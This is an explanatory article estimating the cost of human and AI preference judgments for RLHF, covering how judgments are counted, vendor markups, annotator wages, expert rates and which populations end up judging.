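# What a human or AI preference judgment costs, and which populations a budget can reach

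## Deciding what counts as one judgment and what its cost includes

A preference judgment, or comparison, is one person's or one model's verdict on which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Once a chat model has learned to predict text and reply to questions, companies use these judgments to train it to give replies that people prefer. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A commercial model may need hundreds of thousands or millions of comparisons, so the cost of each one affects how much data a developer collects and whose preferences the data can represent. Figures for that cost range from about a cent to more than ten dollars, partly because human and machine labour differ and partly because people differ in what they count as one judgment and which expenses they include.

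### How judgments train a chat model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, people compare answers, and the developer uses their judgments to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

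*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that reply. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer together make up one judgment.

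To learn from it, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores with verdicts. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a two-point lead about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the verdicts in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so nobody has to give absolute marks, which people are not good at doing. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that annotators struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when they had to give a number.

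Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chat model directly on the pairs but still requires the same judgments.

The judgments come from four main sources. A labelling vendor recruits, trains and manages annotators and sells their judgments to developers. Many of these annotators are crowdworkers, who are paid by the task or hour and need no expertise in the subject. Domain experts are annotators with a qualification in the subject of the prompt, such as medicine, law or programming. A survey panel is a standing pool of people who take paid online studies, and researchers can select participants from it by age, sex or other traits. With AI feedback, a language model judges the answers to a prompt in place of a person.

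### Pairs, rankings, ratings and conversations

Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more in 2026, and says the cost could exceed ten dollars per prompt. One prompt can have many comparisons, so ten dollars per prompt and one dollar per comparison may be the same price.

The simplest unit is a pair, where an annotator compares two answers and picks the better one. Ziegler and colleagues instead asked annotators to pick the best of four, so that the effort of reading and understanding the prompt was spread over more answers. Each pick shows that the winner beats the other three answers, but not how those three rank. Their summarisation models learned from 60,000 picks, which the paper's abstract calls comparisons. At three pairs per pick, that amounts to up to 180,000 pairs.

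A full ranking yields even more. Annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers per prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The reward-model dataset had about 33,000 training prompts, so it holds about 33,000 judgments if each ranking counts as one, or between about 198,000 and 1.2 million if each pair does and no annotator declared a tie.

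Those pairs carry less information than the same number of separate ones. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled them into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training examples too closely and predicting new verdicts less well. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The pairs overlap partly because, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the other three results follow. Three of the six pairs in a ranking of four answers are therefore enough to fix the order, as are eight of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine. Six pairs per ranking of four is an upper limit, and three is a more cautious count.

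An annotator may score answers one at a time, say from 1 to 5, and leave the developer to construct pairs afterwards. The number of judgments then depends on what the developer counts. Four rated answers to one prompt are four judgments if each rating counts as one, or six if each pair does and all the scores differ. A simple recipe that Lambert describes keeps only one pair per prompt, matching the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one.

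In a conversation, the annotator may compare two answers only at the last turn or at every turn. If they compare at every turn, the chat usually continues from the chosen answer, and each turn can become a separate training example, so a five-turn conversation may contain five pairs. PRISM has several such units, and its cost per judgment depends on which one a buyer counts.

A small change to the task can also greatly change the cost per pair. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and each rewrite supplied a further pair, so one task produced 10.4 pairs on average. This cut the time per pair from 419 seconds to about 44, and the cost from $2.33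 to $0.24 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. The extra pairs are synthetic. The annotator marked a fault, and the corrected text is labeled as preferred in the training data. The cost per human judgment therefore differs almost tenfold depending on whether a buyer counts such pairs as human judgments.

It can also be unclear what counts as one judgment in AI feedback. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each pair 32 times, with the two answers in random order, and kept the majority verdict, so each label combines 32 model verdicts.

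### Pay, price and full cost

Even after the unit is settled, "cost" can mean three different amounts. Pay is what the annotator receives. Price is the developer's bill, which adds the vendor's or platform's charges to the pay. Full cost adds the developer's own spending on staff time, discarded data, and the model calls that produce the answers.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports the first two amounts separately. The researchers used Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, to collect 5,000 labels for a study of hate speech on TikTok. The annotators received £234: £18 for a test, £54 for a pilot and £162 for the main round. Prolific charged a further £77.92, or a third more. At the study's exchange rate, the pay was 6.2 cents per label and the price was 8.3 cents, so reporting only the pay would understate the price by a quarter. At the paper's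 stated rate of £9 an hour, £234 covers 26 hours of work, or about 19 seconds per label. Reading two long answers takes far longer, so 8.3 cents is no guide to the price of a preference judgment.

The expenses that price leaves out of the full cost are harder to see. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a labelling vendor. Its researchers also ran a screening test, trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The annotators' pay doesn't include the cost of that work.

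Discarded data can cost more than any of this. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, small by industry standards, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. He thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model. Vendors also often discount the first batches to win a customer, so the first invoice may understate later prices.

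These distinctions can change a cost estimate substantially, as the human figure in Banerjee and colleagues shows. They wanted to compare human and synthetic data at equal cost but had no direct price for the human data. They therefore took a 2022 project's reported crowdworker costs of at least $60,000 and divided by its number of samples, about 39,000 in the project's paper or 45,000 in the public release. This gives roughly $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, and they adopted $1.30. They call it an estimate of what it would cost to commission similar data again, and they apply it to datasets that other teams collected under quite different conditions, including one drawn from existing Reddit posts. The human figure covers only annotator labour, while their figure of one to two cents per synthetic pair includes writing the conversation and both answers as well as the 32 votes. Adding a cent or two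 for text generation would barely change the human figure. Adding staff time and discarded data could raise it considerably, and since the $60,000 is itself a minimum, $1.30 is best read as a low estimate.

### A working formula

The expenses fit into one line:

cost per usable judgment = (hourly rate × minutes per judgment / 60 + platform fee + model calls + share of recruitment, training and staff) / share of judgments kept

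Every term inside the brackets is an amount per judgment. Recruitment and training are mostly fixed costs, so the amount they add to each judgment depends on how many judgments are collected. For example, $10,000 of onboarding adds $20 to each of 500 judgments but two cents to each of 500,000. If the developer has only a vendor's quote, it replaces the first two terms and any recruitment and training the vendor handles, since adding those again would count them twice.

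The final division, by the share of judgments kept, spreads the cost of rejected judgments over the rest. If a developer discards one judgment in five, the share kept is 0.8 and each remaining judgment costs 1.25 times as much. If the vendor replaces rejected work for free, the developer should leave those rejections out of the calculation. The judgments kept may still be noisy or biased, which calls for a separate discount.

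An average time per judgment is much more useful for estimating cost than a typical-looking example, because times vary widely. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. At $20 an hour, the fastest pair would cost under six cents in pay and the slowest $1.67.

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants rankings of four answers to each of 10,000 prompts. Annotators earn $20 an hour and need six minutes per ranking, so each ranking costs $2.00 in pay. The platform adds 30 per cent, or $0.60. Generating the four answers costs $0.04. Recruitment, training and staff cost $13,600, or $1.36 per ranking. The total is $4.00 per ranking, or $40,000 for the job. The developer then discards a fifth of the rankings, so each usable one costs $4.00 / 0.8 = $5.00.

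| Unit (invented example) | Pay | Price | Full cost per usable unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, or one prompt | $2.00 | $2.60 | $5.00 |
| One pair, counting the three that fix the order | $0.67 | $0.87 | $1.67 |
| One pair, counting all six | $0.33 | $0.43 | $0.83 |

The developer could truthfully report either 33 cents or five dollars, fifteen times as much, for the same work. The lower figure would also mislead anyone planning a budget. The job yields 48,000 usable pairs, which at 33 cents each would seem to cost $16,000, well under half of what the developer spent.

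### Published, derived and estimated figures

Contract prices would clear up much of this, but developers rarely publish them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 disclosure items, including how they pay their data workers and what the model cost to build. Both items belong to a group of 34 on the resources behind a model, where companies scored lowest, with an average of 9.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three, and Midjourney and Mistral scored zero. The group also covers hardware, energy and data sources, so these scores reflect secrecy about inputs in general, not just labour costs.

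Most cost figures therefore come from academic projects, from calculations on partial data, or from people with experience of the market. The people who paid the Prolific bill published the amounts. The $1.30 from Banerjee and colleagues is calculated from other numbers and inherits every gap in them, including the qualifier "at least". Lambert's figure of a dollar or more is an estimate, as is the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair that *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives for its own annotation.

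## Pricing crowdwork bought from a labelling vendor

Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular chat models. Developers commonly reach these workers through labelling vendors. Because contract prices are mostly secret, a developer has to estimate the price of a judgment from a contract's total, a list price for similar work, or what the workers earn. These estimates range from about twenty cents to more than five dollars per judgment.

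### How a purchase runs

Small developers can struggle to find a vendor. Lambert compares it to buying Nvidia's best chips, since vendors can organise only so many skilled people at once and serve large customers and famous names first. Some vendors have failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. The fine print often forbids customers to publish the results, which prevents them from releasing an open dataset.

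Vendors also differ in quality. When Meta bought example answers to train Llama 2, its 2023 chat model, the choice of vendor markedly changed the model's performance, according to a passage from Meta's paper that Lambert quotes in *Llama 2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. The same price may therefore buy better data from one vendor than from another.

The developer and the vendor then agree on a schedule and on very detailed instructions, which set priorities and give rules for awkward cases. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, and a developer has to book work on mathematics or coding weeks in advance. Once the work is booked, the developer often can't simply postpone it.

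Developers rush to collect preference data because it goes out of date. Annotators compare answers from the developer's current model, and as that model changes, the reward model has to score answers unlike the ones it learned from. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta kept collecting comparisons on the newest version of its model for this reason. Developers need their training and testing software ready before the first batch arrives. Otherwise they can't tell the vendor what to fix, and the data may be out of date before they use it.

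In Lambert's example of a six-week, $500,000 contract, the developer hopes its model will improve by week four or five. A team doing this for the first time may see no improvement by then and still have to finish the contract, collecting judgments on answers from a model it doesn't trust.

### From a contract to a price per judgment

Lambert gives no source for his 2026 figures of about $1 or more per judgment and sometimes above $10 per prompt, and he doesn't break them down by task, vendor or country. He does have experience as a buyer. Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* mentions a small paid data contract from his time at Hugging Face. His $1 figure is a reasonable starting point for a budget, but he says "or higher", so it is closer to a minimum than an average.

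A $500,000 contract buys 500,000 judgments at $1 each, or 50,000 prompts at $10 each. If the vendor delivers the $1 judgments in six equal batches and the developer discards half the data in the first two, five-sixths of the judgments remain, and each usable one costs $1.20.

Developers also discard judgments that the annotators made correctly. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use preference data, quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that they left out of a 2022 dataset all ties and every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference. Some answers really are almost equally good, so these judgments aren't errors, and a vendor would have little reason to replace them for free.

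### The 67-cent estimate

A lower figure comes from a Google study of whether language models can replace human judges. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that a human judgment costs 67 cents, against six cents for one from a model. They based the human figure on a list price from Google Cloud, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units for people to classify text. A unit was 50 words, so the midpoint is about 11 cents per 50 words. An annotator had to read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, 304 words in all on average:

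304 words × $0.11 / 50 words = $0.67

The two ends of Google's price range give 55 and 78 cents.

The price of 67 cents is an estimate. Nobody paid it for the judgments in the study, because the human preferences came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had already released. Lee and colleagues took Google's price for sorting text into categories and assumed that comparing two summaries costs the same per word. They acknowledge leaving out the cost of training annotators and the difference in price between experts and crowdworkers. The estimate also excludes discarded judgments and the developer's own staff, so it doesn't cover the full cost.

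The list price is also out of date. Google has deprecated its Data Labeling API, the software interface to its labelling service, and removed the source code of a library for using it, according to Google Cloud's documentation page *Google.Cloud.DataLabeling.V1Beta1*. A developer shouldn't budget on the 67 cents, though it still shows roughly what a short reading task cost in 2023.

### What Llama 2's judgments may have cost

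Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its commercial model Llama 2, more than eight times as many as Anthropic's two public datasets combined. It held back 1,000 from each batch to test its reward models. Lambert counts 14 batches, which would make the held-back comparisons about one per cent of the total. The reward models were still improving when the data ran out, so the *Llama 2* paper suggests that more judgments would have helped.

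Outsiders have had to estimate what Meta paid for its comparisons. Lambert first put the total at $20 million to $25 million, then corrected it to about $8 million in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* because he had confused prompts with conversation turns. Meta would have paid about $14 per comparison at $20 million, or $5.64 at $8 million. The correction is rough, because Lambert describes the error as a factor of two in one post and points to four turns per prompt in the other, and neither factor reduces $20 million to $8 million. Both totals are based on an assumed market rate rather than an invoice.

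Sarr (2025), in *The Economics of Alignment*, prices the same data at only $300,000 to $670,000. He rounds the number of comparisons down to a million and values each at 30 to 67 cents. The 67-cent figure comes from Lee and colleagues, who calculated it from a rate for plain text classification, but Sarr describes it as a price for complex or expert work.

The length of the texts explains part of the difference between 67 cents and $5.64. A prompt and two answers in Meta's data come to about 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words at a typical three-quarters of a word per token. Labelling that much text would cost 82 cents at Google's old rate, or about $1.70 if the annotator also has to read the conversation so far. Besides picking the better answer, Meta's annotators rated how much better it was on a four-point scale and, for the safety data, recorded which answers were safe. The vendors' overheads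 and margins may account for the rest, or the assumed market rate may be too high. Lambert's total is still the more believable of the two, since he at least started from vendors' prices for preference data.

Meta probably spent more on preference data for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, than for Llama 2. In Interconnects, Lambert guessed that it spent $10 million to $20 million or more on the final model's preference data alone, based on the Llama 2 numbers and rumours.

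### What vendors bill and what workers receive

Reporters have published far more about what workers earn than about what vendors charge. On Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, the advertised maximum is $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines and $12.50 for Swahili in Tanzania. American doctors can earn up to $180 an hour. The figures are from Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed platform workers for six years. Comparing the Philippine and American rates mixes the effect of country with that of qualification, because cardiologists on the platform design difficult heart cases and review medical reports. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, nevertheless calls the two jobs the same work.

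Many data workers earn less than these maximums. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) puts the average in Brazil at under $2 an hour. In *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta*, published by Diario de León, an annotator in Nairobi who worked on a Meta project for the outsourcing firm Sama said he earned 34,327 shillings a month including a bonus, or just under €250. At 40 hours a week, that is less than €1.50 an hour.

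Tabletowo's *Za grosze godzinami oglądają porno i tortury. Tak się robi AI* retells a 2023 *Time* investigation into Sama's work for OpenAI in Kenya. Workers said they had to read and classify 150 to 250 disturbing passages in a nine-hour shift, for at most $2 an hour. That works out to roughly 7 to 12 cents per passage at most, or about twice as much if the company was right that the quota was half as large.

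Pay is higher at the top of the general market. According to Business Insider, the chief executive of Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers, said in 2025 that Scale and its competitor Surge paid about $30 an hour, while Mercor paid $95. The $30 figure needs some caution because he was describing rivals. Infobae describes a designer who labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and the same work came back days later under another name at $16.

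The clearest figure for a vendor's share also concerns Mercor. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor pays contractors 60 to 70 per cent of its gross revenue, so a customer pays $1.43 to $1.67 for every dollar that reaches a worker. When Mercor started out recruiting software developers, its first client paid $500 a week for one, and Mercor kept a similar share, roughly 30 per cent, according to Contrary Research. Prolific charges less, a third on top of pay, but it supplies study participants rather than a managed workforce.

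The table assumes that a judgment takes four minutes and that 65 per cent of the bill reaches the worker. The 65 per cent is based on Mercor, a marketplace for experts, for lack of a better figure. A vendor of ordinary crowdwork may keep a different share.

| Hourly pay | Basis | Pay per judgment | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Just above the average in Brazil | $0.13 | $0.21 |
| $7.50 | Advertised maximum for Tagalog | $0.50 | $0.77 |
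| $12.50 | Advertised maximum for Swahili | $0.83 | $1.28 |
| $16.00 | Video labelling for Meta, after the cut | $1.07 | $1.64 |
| $30.00 | Scale and Surge, according to a competitor | $2.00 | $3.08 |

Lambert's $1 figure falls between the Tagalog and Swahili rows. However, a vendor that pays low wages doesn't have to charge low prices. If it bills $1 for a four-minute judgment wherever the work is done, it collects $15 an hour. A worker paid $7.50 an hour receives half of that, and a worker paid $2 an hour receives 13 per cent.

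### How the gap arises

Part of the gap covers recruitment, training and checks that the developer would otherwise handle, and the expense of keeping enough workers available for the weeks the customer has booked. Some vendors also run offices and night shifts, as Sama did in Nairobi.

The money may pass through several companies before it reaches a worker. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that run through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. It cites SOMO, a Dutch research centre, which counted at least 30 intermediaries that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use for data work. Each company in a chain has its own costs and normally wants a profit, but Arends gives no figures for what each one keeps. A local firm could in principle offer a shorter chain, but *Labor Power and the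 Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) argues that technology companies prefer large subcontractors because these have a reputation and seem more trustworthy.

Unpaid time makes the gap wider than the hourly rates suggest. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who created mathematics problems for Outlier while studying in Britain. He did two hours of unpaid onboarding and earned nothing for a problem that the model solved too easily. The advertised $50 an hour applied to only half of his tasks, because reviewing other people's problems paid $25. If both kinds of task took equal time, his paid work averaged $37.50 an hour.

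Outlier's terms also let it withhold accrued pay if it decides that a worker broke the rules, Cook reports. In California, Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but denied breaking the law. The judge had not given final approval by mid-November 2026, according to Infobae.

### Who ends up judging

Large pay differences mean that most judgments come from low-wage places even when a developer divides its money evenly. Suppose it spends half its budget on workers who earn $30 an hour and half on workers who earn $2, with the same time per task and the same markup. The lower-paid group produces 15 judgments for every one from the higher-paid group, or 94 per cent of the dataset. Unless the developer reweights the judgments, the lower-paid group's preferences will dominate the reward model.

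One contract can also depend on workers in a single city. Arends reports that Sama made more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi redundant in April 2026 after Meta ended its contract there. Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. When a vendor leaves a country, its workers there can disappear from the next batch for reasons unrelated to whose preferences the developer needs. Even while the contract lasts, the staff of one Nairobi office are people who live within reach of it, passed the vendor's tests and needed the job, so they aren't a representative sample of Kenyans.

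Most of this reporting is about labelling images, videos or harmful text, so it is better evidence of where vendors find cheap labour than of who judged a particular chat model's answers. Meta's comparisons also came from people applying Meta's guidelines, so a Kenyan and an American may give the same verdict because the guidelines require it. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional crowdworkers follow their instructions or their own values. If they follow the instructions, a geographically concentrated workforce distorts the data less, but the developer can't learn from the data what people in either country prefer.

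Low pay also suggests that price doesn't explain every missing group. Swahili speakers paid up to $12.50 an hour cost less than half as much as workers paid $30, so a developer whose dataset includes none has probably left them out for another reason, such as a lack of demand for Swahili answers or a vendor that doesn't recruit in Tanzania.

### Signs of a misleading quote

If vendors quote prices without rejection rates, the one that costs more per usable judgment may look cheaper. If a developer can use 60 per cent of the judgments it buys at $1.00, each usable one costs $1.67. At a vendor that charges $1.30 and delivers 90 per cent usable work, each costs $1.44. The vendor should give separate rejection rates for early and late batches, since the early ones are usually worse, and state in the quote who pays for replacements.

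A quote should also state the time allowed per task, because a vendor that bills $15 an hour can halve its price from $1.00 to 50 cents by allowing two minutes instead of four. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs more than a minute and a half just to read the 375 words of a typical Llama 2 comparison, which leaves less than half a minute to check facts and decide. Clients can also set tight limits. On a project described in Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers who ran over received no pay for it, which gave them a good reason to skim.

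If a vendor's quote leaves out the annotators' locations, the developer can't tell whose judgments it is buying, or whether a low price comes from efficient work or from pay of $2 an hour. It may have to insist on an answer, because secrecy is normal in this market. Platforms often hide the client's name from workers and make them sign non-disclosure agreements, Dias writes, and large technology companies usually don't disclose which suppliers they use. Even a list of countries may not be enough, because it wouldn't show that a worker was a child. In Venezuela, a 13-year-old boy found that he and his father could label pictures of cars and streets on Remotasks and a similar platform, Hive, and he earned 18 cents for a few hours' work, according to Infobae.

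## Pricing judgments by domain experts

A judgment from a domain expert costs more than one from a crowdworker because the expert earns more per hour and takes longer. Someone comparing two summaries mostly has to read them, whereas a doctor comparing two answers about a drug dose has to work out whether either is safe. In a hypothetical case, an expert who earns $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes is paid $25 per judgment, while a crowdworker who earns $15 an hour and takes four minutes is paid $1. The expert's judgment costs 25 times as much, although the hourly rate is less than seven times as high, because the differences in pay and time multiply.

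If the vendor keeps 30 to 40 per cent of the price, as Sacra estimates for Mercor, the developer pays $36 to $42 for a judgment that earns the expert $25. Lambert's figure for an ordinary judgment is $1 or more.

### Hourly rates

Most published rates come from job advertisements. Mercor's undated listing *Expert Model Trainer* advertises a single range of $50 to $140 an hour and names PhDs, lawyers, doctors and financial analysts among the people the company has worked with. In January 2026, Mercor's postings ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, according to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* The company's website claimed an average of $86. Outlier advertises a higher maximum of $180 for American doctors, but few doctors may earn it.

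Researchers have hired qualified people for much less. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 73 people with a computer science degree and a background in software engineering, and paid them €14 an hour. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, researchers paid doctoral students with teaching experience $15 an hour. They paid undergraduates from highly ranked technical universities $5 an hour, half of what they paid crowdworkers on Prolific. The $5 was above the students' local minimum wage, so qualified judges in a country with lower wages can cost less than crowdworkers elsewhere.

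Mercor's rates are closer to what a commercial developer would pay for practising professionals, and demand for such workers is growing. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, now has nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million. Credentials and expertise have the largest effect on a worker's pay, according to Mercor's guide for applicants, *AI Trainer Salary*.

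### Minutes per judgment

The time a judgment takes depends heavily on whether the expert has to check the content. Mokhova's experts compared pairs of short Python programs that solved the same problem but differed in style, such as in the number of comments. Each pair came with a note describing the difference, and the experts only had to say which version they preferred. They judged about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds, which works out at 16 euro cents per judgment.

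Developers needed far longer when they had to find out which program was better. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 18 developers compared programs for correctness, efficiency or security, as well as for general preference. Each comparison took 7.8 minutes on average, with about seven for correctness and nine for efficiency or security. Three developers judged every pair, at an estimated cost of $6.10 per pair, or about $2 per judgment. That estimate assumes California's minimum wage, which is a poor guide to what programmers charge. At Mercor's average of $86 an hour, the same work would cost $11 per judgment and $34 per pair.

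When Mokhova's team asked experts to go back and explain their mildest preferences in writing, the rate fell to about six pairs an hour. Each explanation cost €2.50, roughly 16 times as much as the judgment it explained.

Comparisons of complete pieces of professional work take the longest. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of models on tasks from 44 occupations, in which professionals compared reports, spreadsheets and slides, often after reading reference files. Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes and cost $86 at median American wages. The researchers think $86 understates the market cost because they recruited unusually experienced people. The first review is probably slower because the expert has to learn the task, so a developer can save money by having the same person judge several answers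 to it.

| Judges and task | Hourly pay | Minutes | Pay per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science graduates, style only | €14 | 0.7 | €0.16 |
| Developers checking code, at minimum wage | about $16 | 7.8 | $2.03 |
| The same check at Mercor's average rate | $86 | 7.8 | $11.18 |
| Mercor's range for lawyers, doctors and PhDs | $50–$140 | 15 (assumed) | $12.50–$35.00 |
| Doctor at Outlier's maximum | $180 | 15 (assumed) | $45.00 |
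| First review of professional work, at median wages | about $47 | 109 | $86 |
| The same review at Mercor's average rate | $86 | 109 | $156 |

Discarded judgments raise these costs. For general preference, Liu's team started with 309 programming tasks, removed those where the three developers' verdicts conflicted, and kept one pair of programs from each of 145. If three developers judged all 309 pairs at $6.10 per pair, each pair they kept cost $13, even at minimum wage.

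### A large dataset with specialist judges

NVIDIA bought specialist judgments in quantity for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which collected 40,476 samples, each with a conversation and two possible replies. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, science and programming prompts, and Translated, a language-services company, supplied them for prompts in other languages. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed work experience in software engineering. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

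The paper lists factors that affect Scale AI's pay, including skill and the local cost of living, but gives no amounts. The length of the texts sets a minimum time for the work. An average science sample has about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Experts need additional time to check the science and write the required justification.

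Three to five people judged each sample, so at the illustrative $25 per judgment, a sample would cost $75 to $125 in pay. The 4,918 science samples would cost about $370,000 to $610,000. NVIDIA may have paid much less, but it also paid for samples that it later removed.

The annotators' weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.89 for the science prompts and 0.90 for the general ones. However, the researchers calculated it after keeping only the three most similar verdicts on each sample and dropping samples where even those were far apart, so these figures can't show whether people with degrees agree more than people without them.

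### Who counts as an expert

Some researchers use "expert" for people whose skills are common and cheap to hire. For *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) paid three "expert annotators" about $15 an hour. Their expertise was proficiency in English and familiarity with internet culture. The annotators read a profile of an online community and chose which of two replies suited it better. The term is reasonable for this task, since someone who has never used Reddit might miss the tone. If each judgment took four minutes, it would cost about $1, the same as ordinary crowdwork.

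*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language researchers report on their annotators, uses a stricter scale. Its top level is for people with specialised knowledge relevant to the task, such as doctors, lawyers or trained linguists. Students in a related field and people who self-report relevant experience are one level down, which is probably the highest level CommunityBench's annotators could reach. A developer comparing quotes for "expert" judgments should therefore ask which qualification the vendor checks, and how. OpenAI required at least four years of professional experience for GDPval and put candidates through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Checks like these add a fixed cost that the hourly rate doesn't show.

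### What the premium buys

On technical prompts, paying more for experts mainly raises the chance that the preferred answer is correct. By majority vote, the developers in Liu's study picked the correct program over a faulty one 84.9 per cent of the time. The study had no crowdworker group for comparison, but people who can't read code would presumably do little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

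Expertise has to match the question. The same developers scored 59.7 per cent on security, largely because they rated 73.9 per cent of the pairs as equally secure when one program had a known weakness. None reported low confidence in their security verdicts. A vendor that supplies "programmers" for security questions may therefore deliver confident judgments that are barely better than guesses.

For tasks that need less specialised knowledge, several crowdworkers can come close to one expert. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a domain expert relabelled 120 of the TikTok items without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3 per cent of them, and on 96.3 per cent of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with one another, so one expert label was probably more reliable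 than one crowd label. These results come from a single expert classifying hate speech, and comparing two medical answers could give very different ones. Still, at 8.3 cents per crowd label, the developer could buy many crowd labels for the price of one expert label.

Experts still disagree about matters of taste. Mokhova's experts rated their preferences on a six-point scale, and two experts judging the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 for two people choosing at random. The experts differed by 1.93 on how heavily to comment code, so despite their shared training, they agreed barely more than chance would predict.

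Instructions can increase agreement among annotators, as Meta's guidelines may have done for Llama 2. NVIDIA told its code annotators to check that replies had enough comments and followed established coding styles, so it was paying specialists partly to apply its own rules.

GDPval's professionals agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, and they judged structure, style and appearance as well as accuracy. When OpenAI asked other experts to re-rate tasks where GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, about 23 per cent of their ratings favoured GPT-5. A single $86 judgment can therefore depend on which professional the developer hires.

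Experts have no special authority on contested values. A cardiologist can tell which answer states the risks of an operation correctly, but whether a frail patient should accept those risks for a chance of a longer life depends on what the patient cares about. If a developer uses doctors to judge both questions, a reward model trained on their judgments can't separate their medical knowledge from their personal views.

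### Who drops out

A degree requirement excludes everyone without a degree, even those who otherwise represent the model's users well. Experience requirements also exclude most young adults. GDPval's experts had 14 years of experience on average, so an expert with average experience who started work at 22 would be about 36. The experts also needed a record of promotion and management responsibility, which favours people with high incomes.

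The effect on countries is less predictable, as HelpSteer3-Preference shows:

| Location of annotators | General prompts | Science prompts | Code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and Canada | 85.0% | 86.1% | 35.5% |
| India | 2.8% | 2.5% | 19.9% |
| Egypt | under 0.05% | none | 15.4% |

Requiring a science degree made almost no difference to where the annotators lived, because Scale AI's general pool was already concentrated in three rich countries. The code pool also had an entry requirement but was much more spread out. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may be because India and Egypt have many programmers who work for less than Americans. Mercor's workforce looks more like the general pool. The company told Angelo that 80 per cent of the 30,000 contractors it hired in 2025 were in the United States.

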